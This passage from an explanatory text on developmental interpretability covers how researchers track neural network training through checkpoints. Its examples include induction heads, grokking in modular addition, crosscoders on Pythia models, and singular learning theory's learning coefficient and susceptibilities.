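In another of his examples, two white and two black agents stand in a line, and the line counts as segregated if agents of the same colour are next to each other in two blocks. Eight of the 24 possible orders qualify. A model that placed the agents at random would produce segregation in a third of its runs, but it would explain nothing about real neighbourhoods.

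Language models are a harder case than the blindfolded Anasazi, because nobody believes the Anasazi story, whereas a language model's recipe is a true account of how the model was made. Developers who follow the recipe get a capable model but still can't explain how it works. So growing a system isn't enough to explain it, even when the account of its growth is correct.

Epstein argues that every run of a simulation is a strict deduction from its rules and starting state, even if it uses random numbers, because a computer generates those by a fixed rule. Training a network is likewise a kind of proof that this code, data and sequence of random numbers lead to these parameters. But the proof has far more steps than anyone could follow, so a person can be convinced that training leads to these parameters without having any idea why.

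Growing something is also not always necessary for explaining it. ARC's researchers explained the two neurons in their small network from its finished parameters, without any account of its training. Epstein's motto is plausible for his own question of how a pattern could arise, but it fails for the question of how an existing system works.

### Interpretability creationism

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra thinks that her field pays too little attention to training. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) applies its title to methods that look only at a finished model and ignore how it developed. She writes that for centuries Europeans believed a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest, which it fed more eagerly than its own chicks. Only the cuckoo's evolutionary history shows that the host is being tricked. She argues that someone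 who sees only the final behaviour has trouble telling a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

Biology offers several ways for a trait to exist without being useful now, or for its origin to matter in some other way. Saphra expects to find parallels in neural networks:

- A *vestigial* trait has lost its original function, like the human tailbone.
- Some traits depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye depends on cells that sense light.
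- Traits can compete, so that an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes.
- Others are side effects, as she takes most of our DNA to be.

She has some reason to expect vestigial features in language models. Early in training, the models behave much like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and they show grammatical patterns only later. A part that supported the early behavior might remain after the model has stopped relying on it.

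Saphra's example of a story that needs checking concerns grammar. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar activations. This could mean that the model organises sentences grammatically, or just that those words often occur together. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are close grammatically, but they also occur together often, unlike "uncle" and "football". Saphra thinks evidence from training favours the grammatical explanation, at least for some models. These models learn short-range patterns first, and they learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

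Researchers usually settle such questions by editing the finished model, but she doesn't think this is always enough. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she describes a neuron whose removal makes a model worse at French. The neuron may be part of how the model produces French, or it may interact with so many other parts of the model that removing it causes many kinds of damage. An edit can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where it may behave erratically.

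Saphra suggests that researchers who analyse a finished model repeat the analysis on several checkpoints to see whether their interpretation still makes sense. She accepts that observation alone can't support causal claims. Interpretability researchers have to intervene, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She also accepts that some claims don't require knowing a system's history. Long before Darwin, people knew that eyes see, and a researcher can find out that a neuron is active on a certain kind of word without knowing when it began to do so.

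The main practical obstacle is that companies rarely release checkpoints, and outsiders see more than one training run of a large model even less often.

### Two identical networks

Søgaard describes a case that limits what Saphra's argument can establish. Network A gets its parameters from training, while network B gets exactly the same parameters from a random draw, without any training on data. The two are equally hard to interpret, so Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity doesn't depend on a network's history.

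Such a coincidence is possible but extraordinarily unlikely. If each of the 432 parameters in ARC's network takes up 16 bits and every pattern of bits is equally probable, the chance of drawing that network is about 1 in 10^2081. The coincidence is much more likely with only one weight, as in the two networks above. Both ended with *w* = 1, and no test of their answers could show which of them had learned that value.

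The case shows that a network's history is not part of its mechanism. A and B work in the same way, and in principle someone could discover everything about how they work from the finished parameters. This applies even to Saphra's vestigial features. Calling a feature vestigial means claiming that it does nothing useful now and that it once did. The first claim would be true of both A and B, and researchers can test it on the finished network, but the second is true only of A.

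The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined something similar in 1987, when he described lightning striking a swamp and assembling an exact copy of him by chance. Some philosophers hold that a heart's function is whatever explains why hearts exist, which is pumping blood. On their view, the copy's heart pumps as well as the original's but has no function, because it has no ancestors. Similarly, A has a feature because that feature reduced its errors, while B has it by luck.

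### What can history add?

Real networks with complex abilities have training histories, which can provide evidence about how the networks work. Saphra reasons that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time.

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit and thinks it equally likely to produce some ability or to be an unrelated by-product. She has checkpoints that divide training into 20 equal periods. If the circuit produces the ability, she expects an 80% chance that both appear in the same period. If they are unrelated, and each is equally likely to appear in any period, the chance is 5%. If she finds that both appear in the same period, the circuit is 16 times as likely to produce the ability as to be a by-product, which is a probability of about 94%.

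That figure depends on the by-product being equally likely to appear at any time. If many parts of the network change at once, an unrelated circuit might have a 40% chance of appearing in the same period as the ability, which would lower the probability that the circuit is responsible to 67%. A researcher can get better evidence by training several networks from different random starts and checking whether the ability is consistently stronger in those with more of the structure. Saphra considers this variation between runs a useful tool, though many researchers ignore it.

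History can also explain why a mechanism exists, which even a complete description of the mechanism would not. A full mechanistic account of the network that called a goat "dog" would trace that answer through every connection. It wouldn't include the fact that dogs were common in the training data, since that fact isn't in the network. But an engineer needs that fact to prevent the same mistake in the next network.

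Running A's recipe again with a new random start will probably produce another network with similar abilities. Repeating the random draw that produced B will almost certainly produce a useless network, even though A and B are identical. Knowing how A developed therefore helps us make predictions about networks that don't exist yet.

It adds less to predictions about A itself. If engineers trained A and B further on the same data in the same order, both would change in exactly the same way, except for a small difference if the training algorithm keeps running averages of its recent adjustments. Many algorithms use these averages to choose the next adjustment. They are a trace of A's past that its parameters don't contain, so B would have to start without them.

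## What does following a network through training reveal?

Researchers follow a network's development by applying the same measurement to each of its checkpoints and looking for when the result changes. If a structure and an ability appear at about the same time, researchers can then intervene, for example by training another network in which the structure can form earlier and checking whether the ability also appears earlier.

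### When does an ability appear?

When an ability appears during training depends partly on how it is measured. As with three-digit addition, an all-or-nothing score such as accuracy can hide steady progress. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested models on a task that involves repeating earlier text. Accuracy began to improve slightly later than the average rank of the correct token, because accuracy rises only when the correct token ranks first.

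The time axis can also make gradual change look sudden. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic scale, with equal spaces between steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If an ability grows at a constant rate from 0% at the start of training to 100% at step 100,000, it reaches only 10% by step 10,000, so the other 90% of its growth appears in the last quarter of the graph. Widely spaced checkpoints have a similar effect, since any change between two of them looks like a jump however long it took.

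The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations by a matrix, the *readout*, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The readout starts out random and has to be trained like the rest of the network, so the activations can contain information before the model's answers reflect it, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Read Out*. They gave models from the open Pythia family sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". At training step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost every time from the activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter model whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was no better than chance.

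A classifier can find information that a model doesn't use, so this alone doesn't show that the readout was limiting the model. But He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. In the model with the slowest readout, the outputs caught up with the activations by step 2,048, and in the others by step 1,024. The final losses were almost the same. The models had only 31 million parameters, so the effect may be smaller in large models, and each speed was tested in only one run. Still, the result means that a date taken from a model's answers early in training may be the date when the readout improved.

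### Induction heads

The best-known study of this kind is by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They wanted to explain *in-context learning*, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their proposed explanation is a circuit of two attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose the text so far is "red kite blue moon red":

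1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer copies into each position a record of the word before it. The position of "kite" now carries the information "follows red".
2. At the second "red", an *induction head* in a later layer looks for a position marked "follows red". It finds "kite" and makes the model more likely to predict that word next.

The circuit works for any words, including random sequences that were not in the model's training data. The second head depends on the output of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form this circuit.

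Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the advantage at the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the usual unit of loss, and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. The change was large enough to show up as a small bump in the training loss, which averages over so many words that learning arithmetic, for instance, would barely affect it.

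The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from such a circuit. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each attention head could mix information about a word with information about the word before it. This built the first step of the circuit into the model. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change. They also switched off individual heads in trained models and found that, in small models made up only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

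The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off attention heads in these models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so two unrelated changes could easily fall between the same two checkpoints. They also point out that the models may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would let induction heads and other circuits form at the same time.

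Later results suggest that other circuits do matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Aoyama and colleagues also cite Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, who traced models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt mainly to a different set of heads. Induction heads are therefore a well-supported explanation of in-context learning in small models, but probably only part of the explanation in large ones.

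### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

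They first worked out how the finished network does the sum, and found that it treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, 7 + 8 becomes 210° + 240° = 450°. That is a full turn plus 90°, which stands for 3. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

- cos(210° + 240°) = cos 210° × cos 240° − sin 210° × sin 240° = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
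- sin(210° + 240°) = sin 210° × cos 240° + cos 210° × sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and 90°. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers, neighbouring angles are so close that the runner-up would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network avoids this near-tie by doing the calculation at five *frequencies*, which means multiplying all the angles by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, and adding up the scores. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it about −2. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised its loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered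 the loss by 70%.

They then used the five frequencies to measure progress at earlier checkpoints:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain. It falls as the trigonometric method improves.
- *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs without the five frequencies. It is low if the network can answer them from memory.

Training divides into three phases on these measures, although the ordinary loss on new pairs shows little sign of progress before the third.

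| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

The network had therefore built most of the general method well before it could answer new pairs. The delay probably occurred because what remained of the memorised solution interfered with the answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later phases to *weight decay*, a part of training that constantly shrinks the parameters. Weight decay favours the trigonometric method because it works with smaller parameters than memorisation does. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and without it or some similar pressure, they never did.

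Further experiments support this explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They correctly predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples.

Nobody could have calculated the restricted loss halfway through training, because the five frequencies come from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, measures of hidden progress are usually derived this way, from a network that has already been trained. The developmental explanation of grokking therefore depended on having a mechanistic one first. Such a measure also tracks only the mechanism that survived, and could miss a different solution that formed and then disappeared.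 Even with this measure, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Other researchers use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to look for stages in training without knowing the mechanism.

### Tracking thousands of features at once

A *crosscoder* can track many features without anyone choosing them beforehand. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several checkpoints together. Each feature has one dictionary entry, with a separate vector for each checkpoint whose length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. If the feature doesn't exist at a checkpoint, the crosscoder's training pushes that length close to zero.

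In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to one layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. Some features, which respond to particular tokens, are already present in the randomly initialized network and gradually fade. Most others begin to form around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Features also change direction sharply around then, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

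Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the *statistical learning phase*, the model learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible with that knowledge alone. In the *feature learning phase*, it reduces the loss further by forming features and packing more and more of them into the same activations. The evidence for the first phase is good because the lowest achievable loss can be calculated without the crosscoder, while the evidence for the second depends more on how well the crosscoder finds the model's features.

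More complex features tend to form later in training, though the relationship is only moderate. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the correlation between its ratings and the time when each feature was strongest was 0.31.

Features can also replace one another while the model keeps doing the same task. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore "desk" and match the verb to "teachers". In the smaller Pythia model, features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" appeared later. Different features contributed most to the answer at different points in training. Someone who looked only at the model's accuracy would miss these changes.

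*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a similar pattern when models learn new facts through continued training on fresh text. The model first forms a rough circuit whose components keep changing. After a turning point, the components stay largely the same, and further training makes the circuit more efficient.

Even with crosscoders, it is hard to date when an ability appears. Ge and colleagues found that features associated with induction mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the larger model. But Howe (2026), in the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found strong induction heads by about step 1,000 in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since other evidence suggests that induction heads form at about the same point in small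 and large models. It is more likely that the model learns early on to copy a random sequence, then spends much longer developing specialised features that use this basic ability.

### Abilities that form and fade

Most features last once they have formed. Ge and colleagues report that the typical feature is present in more than 60% of their checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and is present in 60% of all the checkpoints has lasted nearly to the end of training.

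Some features disappear during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares small groups of checkpoints from the same model and reports that low-level features, such as one for the ending "-ists", fade. Features that detect grammatical patterns strengthen and are well established by 286 billion tokens of training.

The number of fading features depends heavily on which checkpoints researchers include. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and classified 24% of its features as decaying early. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Nearly all of these features therefore reflected the first moments of training, and losing them probably did the model no harm.

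In a few cases, whole abilities also fade. Howe measured how strongly the best induction head in each model attends to the right position, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the score rose to 0.93, then dropped to 0.36 after 67 billion tokens. This is one small model, and the drop was only partial.

A clearer case comes from an artificial task. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers to label pictures, which the models could do either by using examples earlier in the same sequence or from memory. The models first learned to use the examples, then relied increasingly on memory and lost the ability to use the examples. Their training loss kept improving as this happened, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the change. A researcher would also have no reason to suspect from the finished model alone that it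 once had this ability.

### Does the same order recur?

If every training run took a different path, a study of one network would reveal little about the next. For induction heads, the path is fairly regular. Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict when these heads start to form from two settings, the number of sequences in each update (*B*) and the length of each sequence in tokens (*C*):

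- number of updates before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the sequence length to 2,048 reduces this to about 1,800, although the model will have read 60 million tokens by then instead of 46 million. The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to it did not significantly improve the fit. The timing also varied little when the researchers repeated six of the configurations from two more random starts.

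The prediction is approximate for any one model. Each Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so by the formula the change should come after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found hardly any copying at 1.07 billion tokens and strong copying at 2.1 billion, so the change came somewhat later than predicted.

Howe also trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They began to copy repeated sequences between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. In all 30, the previous-token head formed first, typically 975 steps before copying began. Runs in which the head formed sooner also began to copy sooner. The same order appeared in public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another open family. After 1 billion tokens, for example, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not yet copy.

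This order makes sense because an induction head uses the previous-token head's output. But a previous-token head doesn't guarantee that an induction head will follow. Howe designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous word is useful in itself, and trained ten networks on it that could not develop induction. All ten still formed a previous-token head.

The evidence beyond this one circuit is more mixed. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released nine additional training runs for each of five small Pythia models. Training was highly consistent across sizes and random starts, apart from a few unusual runs. Individual features may be less predictable. In a study by He and colleagues, some readout features in Pythia's smaller models faded early, others lasted and others appeared late. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly all of them lasted, while in OLMo-2 most appeared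 late. These proportions also changed with the crosscoder's settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the models themselves.

### AlphaZero and the history of chess

Humans have recorded their own progress in chess, so researchers can compare a network's development with theirs. In 2021, Thomas McGrath, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and colleagues tested how well a simple formula could predict human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, from AlphaZero's activations at different checkpoints in its training. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary of the results, AlphaZero acquired many of these concepts between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and reinvented human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

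AlphaZero began training with a nearly even spread of first moves and gradually narrowed it down. By contrast, human players in the earliest recorded games overwhelmingly began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries.

The difference probably comes more from where each started than from how they learned. A random network does not favor any opening, whereas people learn from teachers and books and imitate strong players. So AlphaZero and human players acquired some of the same knowledge but went through different stages. McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they already knew to look for, whereas Schut and colleagues later searched for unfamiliar ones and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

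### Which models can researchers follow?

Few public models have checkpoints from early enough in training. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only suitable family for studying when induction heads form. They expected OLMo's first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, to be too late. That was too pessimistic, since Howe later found that OLMo could still only partly copy after 8 billion tokens. But a study can easily miss a change if nobody saved a checkpoint at the right time, and retraining the model to fill the gap is expensive.

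Storage and analysis also become more demanding. At two bytes per parameter, all 154 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model take up about 2.1 terabytes, and the same number for a trillion-parameter model would take up about 308. A crosscoder's computation and memory needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues used only 32. The work on grokking required extensive manual analysis of a single one-layer network, and the resulting progress measures apply only to the kind of task that network learned.

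The largest language model in these studies has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The studies also focus on the stage when a model learns to predict text. Researchers know much less about how abilities develop during the reinforcement learning that follows, though that stage can change a model's behaviour considerably, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's control over its written reasoning.

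## Can stages be found without first knowing the mechanism?

Nanda and colleagues could measure hidden progress towards grokking only because they had already worked out how the trained network does addition. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues proposed *developmental interpretability*, a research programme that aims to find the stages of training without that knowledge. They hypothesise that much of a network's structure forms in fairly short transitions. With a general-purpose measurement that detected these transitions, researchers would know which checkpoints to examine. Developers might also be able to stop or change training when an unwanted ability begins to form.

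Many people now use the name for any study that applies interpretability tools to a series of checkpoints, as the crosscoder studies do. The original programme is narrower. Its researchers treat training as if it were an idealised form of statistical learning. They use a theory of that learning, *singular learning theory*, founded by Sumio Watanabe, to predict stages and design measurements, and then try both on networks trained in the ordinary way.

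### Many settings, one behaviour

The theory starts from the fact that different parameter settings can give a network the same behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *a*, then by a weight *b*, and the right answer is always six times the input. Weights of 2 and 3 work perfectly, as do 1 and 6, or 4 and 1.5. The network has two parameters, but the data determine only their product, so counting parameters overstates how complex the solution is.

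The *learning coefficient*, λ, is a better count. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of it for the neighbourhood of a single solution. They consider all the nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the solution's, and ask how fast the volume of this region shrinks as ε does. Apart from a logarithmic factor that some solutions have, the answer is:

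- volume ≈ *c* × ε^λ, where *c* is a constant

With a single parameter *w* whose best value is 0, the volume is just a length:

- If the loss is *w*², it stays below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, and a network with *d* parameters that all behave like *w*² has a λ of *d*/2. The network with weights *a* and *b* has a λ of 1/2 instead of 1, because only one combination of its weights affects the loss.

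λ does not measure how steeply the loss rises. If the loss is 100*w*², the range of good settings is ten times narrower than for *w*², but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2.

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when halving an error that is already small. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in that it needs little precision, but it may not be easy for a person to understand. They also trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most versions reached almost no error on the training images, but the settings that led to higher accuracy on new images also led to lower estimates of λ.

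### When does a complex solution win?

Singular learning theory describes a *Bayesian* learner. Such a learner doesn't settle on one parameter setting. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts that probability towards the ones that predict the data well. Watanabe found a formula for how much probability ends up near each solution. Its leading terms give a quantity called the *free energy*:

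- free energy ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the solution's average loss per example, and the logarithm is natural. The solution with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Loss adds to the free energy in proportion to *n*, while complexity adds only in proportion to log *n*, so a simple solution is favored when there are few examples, and a more accurate one may replace it as *n* grows.

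For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50.

| Examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 435 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 |

The switch, a stage boundary in the theory's sense, comes when 0.01*n* = 45 log *n*, at about 48,600 examples. By these leading terms, the probability of the complex solution rises from 1% to 99% over only about 1,000 examples, even though neither solution has changed.

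Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, instead moves a single parameter setting downhill in small steps, so it can't jump to a distant solution just because that solution has a lower free energy. A training step also isn't equivalent to an extra example. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, acknowledge that the link between the two kinds of learning is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Some of that support comes from Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, who found in 2023 that very small networks went through rapid transitions under both, and that estimates of λ changed suddenly at the same time. The theory is therefore a reason to measure λ during training, but only experiments can show whether changes in λ mean anything.

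### Estimating λ at a checkpoint

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead start from a checkpoint and let the parameters wander. Each step combines a small move that lowers the loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The procedure is called *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. If the parameters can wander without raising the loss much, λ is low:

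- estimate of λ = *n*β × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

The number β sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. With *n*β = 1,000 and no pull, the average loss is 0.0005 when the loss is *w*² and 0.00025 when it is *w*⁴. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 0.5 and 0.25, the correct values of λ.

A strong pull distorts the estimate. If its strength is γ, the estimate for *w*² becomes *n*β/(2*n*β + γ). With γ = 2,000, this is 1,000/4,000 = 0.25, the same estimate *w*⁴ gave without the pull. But if the pull is too weak, the parameters may move to a different solution. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, a 2025 study that uses λ to follow list-sorting transformers, sets γ between these two extremes.

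The same thing happens in real networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the trained model fixed and changed only the sampling settings. The estimate of λ changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. The paper concludes that exact comparisons with theory are difficult, and that researchers should compare only estimates made with the same settings.

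*From Global to Local* (2025) warns that, with bad settings, the standard procedure can give plausible but inaccurate results. It recommends a variant that adapts its step sizes and fails visibly when they are too large. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss spikes, never levels off, or levels off at different values in separate runs, but leaves testing the robustness of this selection to future work. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of volume that needs fewer samples and doesn't use the pull, which the paper calls ad hoc.

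Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear functions, for which the true λ is known from theory. Its use during training is less well justified, because λ is defined only at a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point, and a network in training usually isn't at one. The estimates are often stable anyway, but nobody has fully explained why. A rise or fall in the estimate, measured with the same settings throughout, is therefore more informative than any single value.

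### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained two small transformers, estimated λ at many checkpoints, and smoothed the estimates into a curve. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off, and only then compared the stages with separate measurements of the models' behaviour and structure.

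One model was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. It had five stages.

| Training steps | What the model learned or formed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of each token's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit |
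| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit, and in-context learning |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

A specific test supports each entry. For the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs. The match was closest around step 900, when the model was 0.3 nats short of the best possible score. For the second, they removed the information about position, which made almost no difference before step 900 but increased the loss afterwards. For the induction circuit, they measured how strongly each head attends to the positions it should.

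The other model had about 50,000 parameters. It read examples of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and had to predict the next output. For the first 1,000 steps it learned to always predict close to zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. From then until step 40,000 it learned to use them. In the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant in the fifth stage.

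The stages recurred across training runs. In five runs of the language model from different random starts, the first four stages always appeared, although the last one split into three in some runs. The smaller model went through the same five stages in all five of its runs. λ also revealed changes that simpler measurements missed. The language model's stage boundaries were not clearly visible in its loss, and standard measures of how steeply the loss rises missed three of the four boundaries in the smaller model.

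The exact boundaries, however, depend on choices such as the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat the curve has to be, and whether time is on a logarithmic scale. Hoogland and colleagues also knew what to look for, because they had deliberately chosen a type of model in which Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads. A stronger test would be to detect a stage and then discover a mechanism that nobody had expected. Hoogland and colleagues had a chance to do this with the final stage of each model, but their search found nothing.

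λ sometimes fell during training, which is harder to explain. It fell while the language model formed its previous-token heads, and it fell a lot in the third and fourth stages of the smaller model. In those two stages, many weights in the smaller model's last normalisation layer went to zero, so its output came to depend on only a few of its internal values. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the fall, since parameters that no longer affect the output add nothing to λ. A learner can lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but they regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

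A stage that λ detects correctly still needs to be interpreted. The curve showed that something changed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but separate tests of attention heads were needed to show that an induction circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues haven't shown that changes in λ cause changes in structure or behaviour, or the reverse.

### Linking parts of a network to its data

A single number for the whole network can reveal only large changes. Researchers have therefore estimated λ for one attention head at a time, by letting only that head's parameters vary. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Garrett Baker and colleagues measured how each part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. They call this response a *susceptibility*, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to, for example, a magnetic field.

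To calculate a head's susceptibility to one token in the training text, researchers let the head's parameters wander and record two things at each step. These are the rise in the model's average loss, and the difference between its loss on that token and its average loss. Then:

- susceptibility = −covariance(rise in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

If disturbing the head always changes the loss on the token by the same amount as it changes the average loss, the susceptibility is zero. A value far from zero means that the head matters either more or less for this token than for others. Researchers can measure this without changing the data or retraining the model.

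Wang and Murfet report that in a 3-million-parameter language model, the second-strongest pattern in these susceptibilities separates the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. Most of the tokens associated with this pattern repeat an earlier sequence in the text. Susceptibilities also partly agree with sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and half of the groups matched sparse autoencoder features from a 70-million-parameter one.

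The same approach can connect individual training examples to stages. Influence estimates usually treat an example's effect as fixed, but *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives from singular learning theory that the effect should rise and fall during training, peaking at the transitions between stages. The effect may change because the network is learning different things at each stage. For example, in McClelland's network of living things, a fact about dogs should help the network learn about goats while it is learning what animals have in common, but hurt once it has to tell the two apart. Measuring that fact's influence only at the end of training could therefore mislead an engineer about its earlier role.

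### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse. Instead of asking how a change in the data would affect a network's parts, they choose an effect and calculate which change in the data should produce it. They call this *patterning*. If giving a token 1% more weight changed some measurement by 0.2, for instance, then a change of 0.6 would call for 3% more weight. With many tokens and many parts, the calculation becomes:

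- change in data = χ⁺ × desired change in measurements

χ is the table of susceptibilities, and its pseudo-inverse, χ⁺, gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result.

They first tried to control the induction circuit. They calculated which tokens were most closely tied to it and retrained the model with those tokens given zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, using four random starts for each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed sooner and were stronger. Models trained with the usual weight typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of four often had three.

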